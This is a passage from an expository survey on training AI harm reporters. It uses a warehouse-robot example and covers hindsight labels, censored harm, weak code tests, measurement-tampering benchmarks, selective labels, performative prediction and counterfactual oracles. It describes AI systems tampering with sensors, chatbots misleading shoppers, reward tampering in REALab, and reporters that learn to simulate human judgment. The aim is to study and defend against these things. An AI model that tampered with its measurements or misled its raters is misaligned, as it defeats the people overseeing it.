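The researchers then had 200 people shop with the two finished chatbots. Participants gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and another after the buyers learned whether the product met the requirement.

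| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so their first ratings would not have revealed which one was misleading them. This is good evidence that hindsight produces better labels when people can be talked into a wrong forecast. But the training used simulated raters, and the human participants only evaluated the trained chatbots.

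Simulated hindsight looks attractive for training a harm reporter because no real harm has to occur. Liang and colleagues argue that it works even if the world model makes mistakes, since the chatbot can't influence those mistakes. In the warehouse, such labels might favour a direct translator, because they would follow the world model's predictions and not the actual outcomes. However, someone would first have to make the prediction understandable to a rater. In the shop, the simulated outcome states in words whether the television meets the requirement. In the warehouse, a world model that only renders a picture of an intact box gives the rater no more information than the original video, and a statement about the goods inside would require the translator that the operators are trying to train.

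### Damage that appears too late

Some damage takes time to show. Suppose the 20 hidden crushes are cracked lids on jars of fruit, which the clerk notices only once the fruit has spoiled. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of harm for a lift with latent state $z$ and $F(\tau)$ the share of harm that has become noticeable after a waiting time $\tau$. If nothing else causes spoilage, then

$$\Pr(\text{label is ``harm''}\mid z)=p(z)\,F(\tau).$$

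If the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, $F(\tau)=1-e^{-\tau/10}$. On average, the clerk finds 10 of the 20 cracked jars within 7 days, 15 within 14 days and 19 within 30 days. The direct translator needs more than 10 correct labels on these lifts to beat the human simulator, so a one-week wait leaves the two about even and a two-week wait favours the direct translator.

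Statisticians call an observation *censored* if it ended before the event could appear. "No spoilage after seven days" is true, but recording it as "no harm" is a mistake. If operators know $F$, perhaps from keeping some jars longer, they can correct the observed rate by dividing it by $F(\tau)$. For the cracked jars, dividing the clerk's rate of 50% after a week by 0.5 gives the true probability of 1. The correction fails for damage that takes longer to appear than anyone has waited, because $F$ is then zero for the entire record.

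It also requires the delay to be independent of the latent state. If small cracks in lids always take three weeks to show, and the latent state represents crack size, a reporter can learn to flag only large cracks. Waiting longer helps, but it introduces another kind of error. A jar that was intact when it left the belt may break in the lorry and be wrongly labelled as damaged by the lift.

### Damage that no measurement covers

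Waiting longer doesn't help if the measurement doesn't cover the damage, as with the clerk who checks only the top layer. Software has the same problem on a large scale, because developers often judge a program by running it on test cases, which cover only the inputs that someone thought to test.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) measures how much this can matter by adding stronger tests to two collections of programming tasks used to compare AI coding systems. The systems' average success rate dropped by 14.56 percentage points on SWE-Bench Verified and by 16.46 points on part of SWE-Bench Pro. The Pro tasks were harder, since the best system had solved only 45.89% of them under the old tests, compared with 78.80% on Verified. A difficult benchmark can therefore still have weak tests. If the added tests are fair, a reporter trained on the old results would have learned to call many faulty programs correct.

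### When the measurements are tampered with

Measurement tampering results from the system's own actions, unlike a clerk's blind spot, which exists whatever the robot does. Waiting for the measurement doesn't reveal the harm, because the plan that causes the harm also produces the false reading.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying whether a model's own knowledge can reveal such cases. Each example has a text $x$, several yes-or-no measurements $m_1,\dots,m_k$ and a true answer $y$, which the researchers withhold during training. When all measurements look good, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome is good and a *fake positive* if it is bad. A fake positive is a hidden-harm case because the sensors miss the bad outcome.

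The *trusted set* contains simple cases without tampering, so its measurements are always correct. The *untrusted set* is broader and includes fake positives, which aren't marked as such. Roger and colleagues imagine an AI system that first imitates people, whose actions the overseers understand, and later learns by trial and error to do things the overseers can't understand.

Their SmartVault example is written in Python. A list called "vault" initially contains a diamond, and then a "protector" and a "robber" run several commands that may change the list. Three printouts show the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness and the list's contents. In one fake positive, the protector replaces the code that reports shine and contents, and then the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock.

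| Dataset | Measurements | True answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Printouts of shine, hardness and contents | Whether the diamond is still in the list | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and examines transactions | Whether an AI in the story really earned the required profit | Three methods beat the baselines but stayed far from the ceiling |
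| Text properties | Signs of three specified changes in a revised text | Whether the condition that should trigger those changes was met | Two methods beat the baselines but stayed below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 5 to 10 test cases | Whether a program is correct | No new method beat the baselines |

In the function dataset, a program that should add two numbers might instead double the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 but fails on almost everything else. The function task is the most realistic of the four, except that the model is shown the test cases in advance. For the stories and the text properties, GPT-4, a large language model, provided the answers treated as true, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-4.

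Roger and colleagues scored each method by

$$\Pr\big(\text{score}(x_{\text{real}})>\text{score}(x_{\text{fake}})\big),$$

the probability that a random real positive gets a higher score than a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5. A reporter that predicts the measurements perfectly also scores 0.5, because they look equally good in both cases. The ceiling is the score of a model trained on the true answers.

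### Detecting tampering without examples of it

The researchers started with language models of between 350 million and 7 billion parameters and trained them to predict the measurements. These models serve as the world model. The researchers thought that asking a chat assistant whether the diamond was there would solve at least some of the datasets, but they did not use this method. When a model knows more than people do, they expect such a question to elicit what humans would think, which is the answer a human simulator would give.

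One baseline trains a model only on the trusted set. This is the strategy of learning from easy cases, and the equal-loss argument applies to it. The other baseline trains a model on the measurements in both sets, which rewards the model for predicting the measurements directly. This baseline can still do better than guessing if the model is less confident about the sensors when something strange happens.

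Of the ideas Roger and colleagues tried, the most successful overall was to look for measurements that contradict each other. If the contents printout shows a diamond but the hardness reading doesn't, something has interfered. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal state, to distinguish these cases from the trusted ones. They then applied it to cases where all measurements looked good, hoping to detect tampering that had fully succeeded. In the warehouse, the operators could train a probe on lifts where the camera shows an intact box but the scales show that something has leaked out, and then look for similar internal states among lifts where both readings seem fine.

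Another probe learns to distinguish trusted from untrusted cases, using only those with good measurements. It relies on fake positives being more unusual than real ones. A third method first removes the information about whether all measurements look good. Let $d$ be the average internal state when they all do, minus the average when at least one doesn't, and let $n=d/\lVert d\rVert$. The method replaces each internal state $h$ by

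$$\pi(h)=h-\langle h,n\rangle\,n$$

and trains a probe on the trusted set using what is left. Since a simple probe can no longer read the sensors' joint verdict from the state, it may pick up the truth instead.

*Exclusion fine-tuning* trains the model's overall answer on all the data except untrusted cases where every measurement looks good, because those cases could teach the model to call a fake positive good. It still learns to predict the individual measurements on all the data.

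In one experiment on the diamond dataset, the probe for contradictory measurements scored 0.93, the probe for unusual cases scored 0.91, and exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89. The scores were similar for kinds of tampering absent from training. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to the ceiling. They write in one passage that all the methods were well below it and in another that four were close to it. Replacing Python's keywords with arbitrary letters barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models were mostly using patterns in the data rather than their knowledge of Python.

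An overseer also needs a threshold but has no labelled fake positives to help set one. Roger and colleagues fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all cases with good measurements, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and chose a threshold that should let 5% of the fakes through. It let through 3.8% with one probe and 3.5% with the other. This worked because the real and fake cases formed two fairly distinct groups, which may not happen with messier data.

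On the stories, however, a probe trained on the trusted set did worse than guessing, tending to rank fake successes above real ones. Simple, trustworthy examples can therefore teach a probe a pattern that reverses in harder cases.

In a variation of the story dataset that matters especially for harm reporters, Roger and colleagues added a statement to each story about whether the auditor's findings would contradict each other and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe for contradictory measurements then failed. They suspect that it learned to predict whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering instead of whether there was tampering, which would make it an evaluation simulator of the investigation. Training the whole model from scratch on the same labels brought some versions back to between 0.9 and 0.95. The wrong answer was therefore not inevitable with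 these labels, but earlier training on the measurements had apparently made it easier to learn.

### Is tampering easier to detect than other hidden facts?

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a post from later in 2023, argues that detecting measurement tampering is likely to be more tractable than the general problem of weak-to-strong generalization, though solving the general problem would be more valuable.

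The argument depends on having several measurements. A failed attempt at tampering can leave measurements that contradict each other, for instance if a system fools only one of two cameras. When an honest attempt fails, the measurements usually all show a bad result. Failed tampering can therefore provide training examples for recognising successful tampering, which a single yes-or-no measurement could not provide.

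The other reason concerns why the measurements agree. A diamond that is really in the vault explains the shine, the hardness and the printed contents together, while a successful fake has to produce the same agreement by other means. If the model's predictions reflect this difference, a detector could check whether the measurements agree for the same reason as they do in the trusted set. Exclusion fine-tuning was an attempt to use this idea. But a simpler version without the training on individual measurements scored 0.90, about the same as the full method, so the full method probably succeeds for another reason.

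Roger and colleagues call the argument speculative and give several ways it could fail. Some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. Other people may also try to interfere with the sensors, and if the AI system successfully protects the sensors, its actions can resemble tampering, because in both cases somebody has tried to interfere. The function and text datasets don't have telltale failures, which may be why the methods did worse on them. An ordinary bug can make a program pass some tests and fail others without any tampering.

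*Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers can't construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do, so the method may not apply to those tasks. It also argues that measurement tampering is too hard to distinguish from ordinary *specification gaming*, where a system scores well without doing what its developers intended, to tell when a set of measurements counts as robust.

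The first objection depends on the task. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant, where the overseers can measure in several ways whether the plant is generating electricity. They admit that some outcomes are hard or expensive to measure repeatedly, and expect that overseers will have to judge most actions within about a week. They also agree that even perfect detection of tampering would not be enough for research whose value only becomes clear at the end. The warehouse is more like the power plant, since the operators can add scales and microphones and open a sample of boxes. But if every measurement misses a hairline crack, the measurements agree and there is no contradiction to learn from.

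*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (2025) later used the benchmark to test a method that trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled examples but confidently disagree on some of the new ones. In the vault, one might learn to track the diamond and another the printouts. The paper reports strong performance at detecting tampering, which it calls an early positive sign. Separating the possible answers helps when the labels fit all of them equally well, but someone still has to identify which classifier tracks the truth.

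### Feedback that the system can influence

Roger and colleagues put the tampering into their datasets themselves, so no system was learning to evade the detectors. A planner that learns from its measured results can discover that tampering improves them, and then repeat it. In 2020, DeepMind researchers released REALab, a simulation platform for studying this problem. Most simulations deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't affect, but in REALab the feedback passes through simulated objects that the agent can move.

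The same group proposed *decoupled approval* as a remedy. The agent carries out an action $a$, but the overseer judges a separate action $q$, which the agent draws independently from the same policy $\pi$. Suppose the overseer would honestly give $q$ the approval $A(q)$, and the executed action distorts the report by $C(a)$. A standard learning rule changes the policy in proportion to $\nabla\log\pi(q)$ times the reported approval, so the average change is

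$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(q)\,(A(q)+C(a))\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(q)\,A(q)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(q)\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[C(a)\big].$$

The last term is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi(q)$ is zero. Tampering still corrupts individual reports, but on average this corruption doesn't make tampering more likely. In ordinary training, $q$ and $a$ are the same action, so the distortion rewards the action that caused it.

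The result holds only if the distortion is the same for every action the overseer might judge. If the executed action persuades the overseer to approve specifically of tampering, $C$ also depends on $q$ and the last term no longer vanishes. Decoupling also removes the main advantage of hindsight. The robot hasn't carried out the plan under review, so the overseer can't open the box to check the outcome and has to forecast it again.

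## How do the agent's own choices distort outcome labels?

Suppose the clerk now opens every box and finds all the damage, and no plan interferes with the inspection. The outcome labels are then accurate, but they can still mislead a reporter. A lift the robot never carried out has no outcome to inspect, so the labels cover only the lifts somebody chose to do. When operators respond to a warning, they may also prevent the harm, in which case the box the reporter warned about arrives intact.

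*Selective labels* are outcome labels that exist only for the actions someone took. A prediction has a *performative effect* when the response to it affects the outcome it predicts.

### Lifts that never happened

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains selective labels with bail decisions. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime if released. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can observe either outcome, so the scores have to rely on data about defendants whom earlier judges released. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called *verification bias*. A diagnostic test can seem better or worse than it is if only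 selected patients get the definitive test.

For the warehouse, let $A$ be 1 if the robot carries out a proposed lift and 0 if it doesn't, and let $Y^*$ be 1 if the lift would crush goods. The crush rate over all proposed lifts is

$$\Pr(Y^*=1)=\Pr(A=1)\Pr(Y^*=1\mid A=1)+\Pr(A=0)\Pr(Y^*=1\mid A=0).$$

The records supply every quantity on the right except the last, the crush rate among the lifts that never happened.

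Suppose the planner proposes 200 lifts from steep stacks, and 60 of them, or 30%, would crush something. An experienced operator inspects each stack and lets the robot perform only the 10 lifts that look safe. One of them crushes its goods. The recorded crush rate is 10%, although 59 of the other 190 lifts, about 31%, would have crushed something.

The figure can be even more misleading when missing outcomes are recorded as zeros. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator of selection, so a lift that never happened gets a 0, just like a harmless one. Anyone who mistakes those zeros for observed outcomes will calculate a crush rate of 1 in 200.

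All ten labels are correct, and 10% is a fair estimate of how often a lift goes wrong when this operator approves it. But the planner needs the risk for every stack it might choose. If the operators trust the score and let the robot lift all 200 stacks, they will expect 20 crushes, but there will be 60.

How hard this is to fix depends on how the operator decided which lifts to approve. If the operator judged by the angle of the stack and the latent state represents that angle, the labels are right for straight stacks and missing for leaning ones. If the operator knocked on the boxes to hear how loosely they were packed, approved and refused lifts may have the same latent state, in which case the reporter will give both the low rate of the approved lifts. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* raises the same concern about judges, who may know things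 about a defendant that aren't in the data.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between labels that exist but stay hidden and labels that only the decision can create. If the clerk opened only some of the boxes after lifting, the condition of the others would be hidden, but operators could pay for more inspections. If a box was never lifted, there is no result to look up, and the only direct way to get one is to lift the box and risk damage.

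### Who cancels the lift

How selection affects the direct translator and the human simulator depends on who decides which lifts go ahead. In the example of 1,000 lifts with 80 visible and 20 hidden crushes, suppose the overseers watch the predicted videos and cancel the 80 lifts that look bad. The robot carries out the other 920, and the clerk finds 20 crushes among them. On these labels, the human simulator still makes 20 errors and the direct translator makes none, because the overseers cancelled only lifts on which the two reporters agree.

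Now suppose the operators deploy the direct translator and cancel all 100 lifts it flags. The new records contain only the 900 harmless lifts. Both reporters have zero loss on them, and so does a reporter that always answers "no harm". Operators who retrain on recent outcomes alone would lose the evidence that favoured the direct translator, so they should keep the old labels.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) models a loop of this kind, in which the decision-maker observes an outcome only if the deployed model's own score passes a threshold. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the consequence for an AI system with a gate that selects which candidate interactions to execute. If $p_{\text{cand}}(i)$ is how often candidate $i$ comes up and $e(i)$ the probability that the gate lets it through, the gate's training data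 follow

$$p_{\text{train}}(i)\propto p_{\text{cand}}(i)\,e(i).$$

In the worst case, the gate gives a candidate a low score and suppresses it, so no outcome ever corrects the score. A harm reporter's false alarms would therefore tend to last longer than its missed dangers. If the reporter passes a dangerous lift, the broken goods provide a correction, but if it flags a harmless one, the robot never performs the lift and the false alarm can last indefinitely.

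### A planner that searches for low scores

A planner that searches for plans with low harm scores also tends to select plans whose risk the reporter underestimates. Suppose it considers 100 plans that each have a true crush risk of 30%, and the reporter's scores contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The lowest score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, so the planner picks a plan with a score of about 17.5%. If it considers 10,000 plans, the lowest score will be about 11%, though the true risk is still 30%. A reporter can thus be unbiased over all plans and still badly underestimate the risk of the chosen one, and a more thorough search increases the error.

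Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the reporter misses crushes caused by one unusual twisting motion, a random sample of plans may rarely include that motion, but a planner that discovers the motion can use it for every lift. A test on random plans would show a very low error rate but reveal little about the reporter's accuracy on the plans the robot will carry out.

Outcome labels expose these mistakes, because the chosen plans crush more goods than predicted. But after retraining, the planner may find other plans whose harm the reporter underestimates. Operators can repeat this cycle many times in a simulator without breaking anything real. If the reporter is a human simulator, the search will also find hidden crushes, the examples that training needs to favour a direct translator.

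### When a warning prevents the harm

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a mathematical framework for predictions that influence their own outcomes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces the idea of such predictions to 1928 work on economic forecasting. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. A high predicted risk of readmission can prompt preventive care that keeps the patient out of hospital, while a high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to consider treatment futile, which makes death more likely.

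*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that we want predictions of future risks to become "self-negating prophecies", which prevent the harm they predict. But preventing the harm also changes the label, so accurate outcome labels can favour a human simulator because operators acted on a direct translator's warnings. Suppose the robot slows down for every lift that the direct translator flags, and this saves the goods in 19 of the 20 hidden cases. The clerk correctly labels those 19 boxes "no harm". Against these labels, the direct translator makes 19 errors on the hidden cases and the human simulator makes 1. If nobody had acted on the warnings, the direct translator would have made no errors and the human simulator would have made 20.

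### Retraining without a stable score

Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people use a model with parameters $\theta$. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ as the loss on a case $Z$, the model's *performative risk* is its expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

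Developers usually respond to changing data by *repeated retraining*, which fits each new model to the data produced under the previous one,

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest loss on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data would not improve it. A stable model may not have the lowest performative risk, because using another model might produce data that are easier to predict.

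Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times as much as the parameters or the data. It must also be strongly convex, curving upwards by at least $\gamma$ everywhere. A change in the parameters must shift the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times as much, with $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

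Suppose a score of 10% or more for steep stacks triggers slow handling, which cuts their crush rate from 30% to 6%. The reporter starts with a score of 30%, so the robot slows down and crushes the goods in 6% of lifts. Retraining on these outcomes lowers the score to 6%, which is below the threshold, so the robot returns to normal speed and the crush rate rises to 30% again. No score is stable, because any score of at least 10% leads to a crush rate of 6%, and any lower score leads to a rate of 30%.

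Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The convergence theorem does not apply because a tiny change in the score near the threshold causes a large jump in outcomes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that such jumps are common in practice because decision-makers often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

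A more gradual response can remove the cycle. Suppose the robot slows down in proportion to the score $s$, so that the crush rate is $0.30-0.8s$. For squared error, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.8.

| Round | Score with threshold rule | Resulting crush rate | Score with gradual rule | Resulting crush rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
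| 1 | 30% | 6% | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | 6% | 30% | 6% | 25.2% |
| 3 | 30% | 6% | 25.2% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 6% | 30% | 9.8% | 22.1% |
| Later | Keeps alternating | Keeps alternating | Approaches 16.7% | Approaches 16.7% |

Stability only means that the score matches the outcomes that result from using it. The stable score here is accurate, but the robot still crushes the goods in one in six steep lifts, nearly three times the rate for slow handling.

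Operators could instead look for the score with the lowest performative risk. Under the threshold rule with squared error, that score is 10%, the lowest one that still triggers slow handling. It overstates the 6% risk of a slow lift and understates the 30% risk of a normal one. Here this score happens to keep the goods safer, but *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) warns that deploying a model that maximises accuracy can lead to too much intervention or too little.

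*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. For the steep stacks, pooling all rounds equally would only slow the cycle, because there is no stable score to reach. The pooled rate would fall from 30% to 18% and then 14%, and would drop below 10% after six slow rounds. In the long run, the robot would work at normal speed in about one round out of six.

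*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a *stable mixture*, a random choice among several models such that no single model would have had a lower loss on the resulting data. The method works for convex losses even when the response changes suddenly. In the warehouse, an approximately stable mixture would give a score of 10% five times out of six and slightly less than 10% otherwise. The average crush rate would then match the score, but the robot would handle one in six steep stacks, chosen at random, at normal speed.

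### A separate forecast for each response

The threshold cycle arises because the reporter gives a single score for a risk that depends on how fast the stack is then lifted. Suppose the reporter instead gives two forecasts for steep stacks, a 30% chance of a crush at normal speed and 6% at slow speed. The outcome of a slow lift updates only the forecast for slow lifts. The operators can see that slow handling prevents four-fifths of the crushes, and they can keep using it without making either forecast wrong.

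A world-model planner can already represent this, because it treats a slow lift and a fast lift as different plans and predicts a latent state for each. The operators must therefore pair each outcome with the plan that the robot carried out. In the example with 19 saved boxes, the labels favoured the human simulator because the operators attached the outcomes of slow lifts to the latent states of the fast lifts that had triggered the warnings. If the response to a warning falls outside the plan, such as a worker repacking the box, the operators need to record that too.

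Separate forecasts don't remove the problem of selective labels. Once the robot always handles steep stacks slowly, the operators get no new outcomes for steep stacks at normal speed. If a supplier then changes the packaging, the 30% forecast may become outdated, and the operators couldn't tell from their records.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) proposes a similar separation for clinical risk scores. A baseline model predicts the risk if a patient's existing treatment continues, and an intervention model handles later changes in treatment. Models fitted only for prediction commonly get the direction of blood-pressure drugs' causal effect wrong. Setting the estimate to its causal value makes the model more suitable for comparing treatments but can make its predictions less accurate. The separate baseline model is meant to preserve that accuracy.

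### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In a well-known medical example, a pneumonia model rates patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals treat them more intensively. The prediction is correct while that treatment continues, but a hospital that relied on it to send these patients home would remove the care that kept their risk low. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes the same danger for clinical models inspired by world models, which can forecast well under usual care and still predict poorly what a different treatment would do.

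Good accuracy after deployment doesn't rule out harm either, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023). In their hypothetical example, a medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate and treats only patients with a good prognosis, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients it would help most.

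As an invented example, suppose the two groups are equally large and that, when everyone received radiotherapy, six-month survival was 60% with slow-growing tumours and 40% with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group, but only 20% of the second group survive without it, so the rates under the new policy are 60% and 20%. The extra deaths raise the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half, from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved.

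Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when a change in this ranking accuracy is good news. They assume that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. For a bad outcome, where doctors use the model to treat high-risk patients, the possibilities are:

| Treatment before the model | Ranking accuracy after deployment | Effect of using the model |
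|---|---|---|
| No one | Rises | Harmful |
| No one | Falls | Beneficial |
| Everyone | Rises | Beneficial |
| Everyone | Falls | Harmful |

Before the reporter was introduced, the warehouse robot handled every stack at normal speed. Now it slows down for the steep stacks, which the reporter ranks as most dangerous. If slowing down works, those stacks may become safer than the rest, which would lower the reporter's ranking accuracy. An overseer who monitored only that accuracy might withdraw a reporter that was preventing damage.

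Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model whose predictions are well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because using it has not changed the outcomes. A single score of 30% for steep stacks can stay correct only if nobody responds or the response doesn't help. Separate forecasts for normal and slow handling, however, can both stay correct. The proofs, and simulations with plausible treatment effects, show that a model can be accurate and still harmful without extreme assumptions, but they can't show how often hospitals use such a model.

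### Exploration has a price

The most direct way to get the missing labels is to carry out some lifts at random. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* recommends giving every candidate a minimum probability of execution. Randomising only among candidates that have passed a cut-off is not enough, because the rest are still never executed and errors in their predictions can't be corrected.

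If the operators try 50 randomly chosen steep lifts at normal speed, they should expect 15 crushes. Their estimate of the crush rate will have a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Halving that error takes 200 lifts and about 60 crushes. This may be acceptable if the harm is a crushed jar of fruit, but not if it is an injured worker. To show with 95% confidence that a type of lift injures someone less than once in 1,000 times, the operators would need about 3,000 lifts without an injury.

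A reporter for serious harm is valuable because it warns people before the harm happens, so random exploration defeats its purpose. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a related difficulty in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare. High stakes make careful evaluation of an AI system essential, but they also mean that the available data come from the human decisions the system is supposed to improve.

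Some exploration is safer. The operators can inspect a random sample of boxes that looked fine, try slow handling on stacks that don't seem to need it, or fill test boxes with cheap goods. Random inspection reveals hidden damage without causing more. None of these methods directly shows what a fast lift would do to fragile goods, so the operators have to decide how much to trust a simulator or test boxes as a substitute.

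### Using the outcomes that exist

If the operators know the probability $e(z)$ that the robot carries out a lift with latent state $z$, they can give rare actions more weight. With $N$ proposed lifts, they estimate the reporter's loss as

$$\hat L(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,A_i=1}\frac{\mathbf{1}\big[r(z_i)\neq y_i\big]}{e(z_i)}.$$

A lift with a one-in-ten chance of execution then counts ten times. Suppose the robot carries out all 10 steep lifts that look safe and a random 19 of the 190 that look unsafe. The operators expect about 6 crushes among the 19, which count as about 60. Adding the 1 crush among the safe-looking lifts gives about 61 crushes in 200 lifts, close to the true rate of 30%. But each crush among the 19 adds 5 percentage points to the estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on luck.

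Reweighting fails if the robot never carries out the lifts that look unsafe, because those lifts have no labels to reweight. It also fails if the operator's choice depended on the sound of the boxes and the records contain only the latent state. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* requires two conditions for a single estimate: every kind of case must have some chance of selection, and among cases with the same recorded features, selection must not depend on the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections often work poorly for selective labels even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew.

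Differences between decision-makers can provide evidence about refused actions without a deliberate experiment. If a bolder operator lifts 60 steep stacks out of 200 on another shift, the outcomes reveal something about the stacks that the cautious operator refused. The comparison is fair only if both shifts receive similar stacks.

Experts can also guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery when treatment decisions leave patients' outcomes unknown. It separates cases with observed outcomes from those that depend on imperfect expert guesses. Operators who train a harm reporter should record the same distinction, because labels based on guesses reward the reporter for matching the expert's judgment.

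The operators can bound the true rate for steep stacks instead of guessing it. Anywhere from none to all of the 190 refused lifts might have crushed their goods, so the rate lies between 0.5% (1 in 200) and 95.5% (191 in 200). If they assume that refused lifts are at least as dangerous as approved ones but at most four times as dangerous, the range narrows to between 10% and 38.5%. The operators may still be unable to choose a training label, but they can see that the records don't justify treating 10% as the risk.

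*Hidden Tails* (2026) develops such bounds for tail risk, the average loss in the worst share of cases. It also ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove per unit of cost. When outcomes exist but are hidden, this ranking could help a clerk decide which boxes to open first. For lifts that never happened, the ranking would also have to count the harm from trying them.

### Rewarding forecasts that nobody acts on

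*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a way to stop a prediction from influencing its own score. Its *counterfactual oracle* is an AI system that answers questions and receives a reward only on the rare occasions when its answer stays hidden. On these occasions, called erasure events, an automated process waits for the real outcome and compares it with the answer. At all other times, people can read the answer and act on it.

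The reward is

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question, and $o$ is the answer. The score $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, such as $-(F-o)^2$, whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. The best answer is therefore $\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]$, the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer. For steep stacks at normal speed, that is 30%, and a successful response to the published score can't lower it.

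Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. In erasure events, when nobody saw the predictions, the companies earned fixed profits from 0 to 25. Otherwise, investors and customers reacted to the announced prediction, and a company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the prediction. If a company's fixed profit was 6 and the network correctly predicted 6, announcing the prediction raised the actual profit to 7.8. The network's error went to zero in erasure events but not when its answers were public, as intended, because it was predicting profits without the announcement. An oracle that had to match the public outcome would settle on 10.5 for the same company, because announcing 10.5 would produce a profit of 10.5.

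The method gives accurate answers about harm only if the action in question is carried out during erasure events. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer stays hidden. In the warehouse, the robot would have to perform a dangerous lift at normal speed without a warning. If operators hid 1% of the warnings for 1,000 steep lifts, they would get about 10 usable labels and 3 crushes. They also couldn't ask a backup reporter about the same lift, because the first reporter would then learn to predict what happens after the backup's warning.

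*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with a diagram of two linked worlds, the actual one and one where nobody reads the system's answer. The reward depends only on the second, so the system has no incentive to influence the actual world through its answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variation where erasure events happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real lift has to go ahead without a warning.

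For a harm reporter, this would mean scoring its answer against the world model's prediction of what happens when nobody responds. This has the same problem as simulated hindsight, because a predicted video of an intact box doesn't show whether the goods inside are crushed.

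## What do human interventions and driver takeovers label?

When a worker stops an arm that seems about to crush the goods it is lifting, the label records only what the worker believed. Stopping the arm also prevents the observation that could confirm that belief.

This leaves the lift without an outcome, like the cancelled lifts behind selective labels, but here the developers use the worker's expectation as the label instead. A reporter that learns to predict interventions is therefore explicitly trained to predict a human's decisions.

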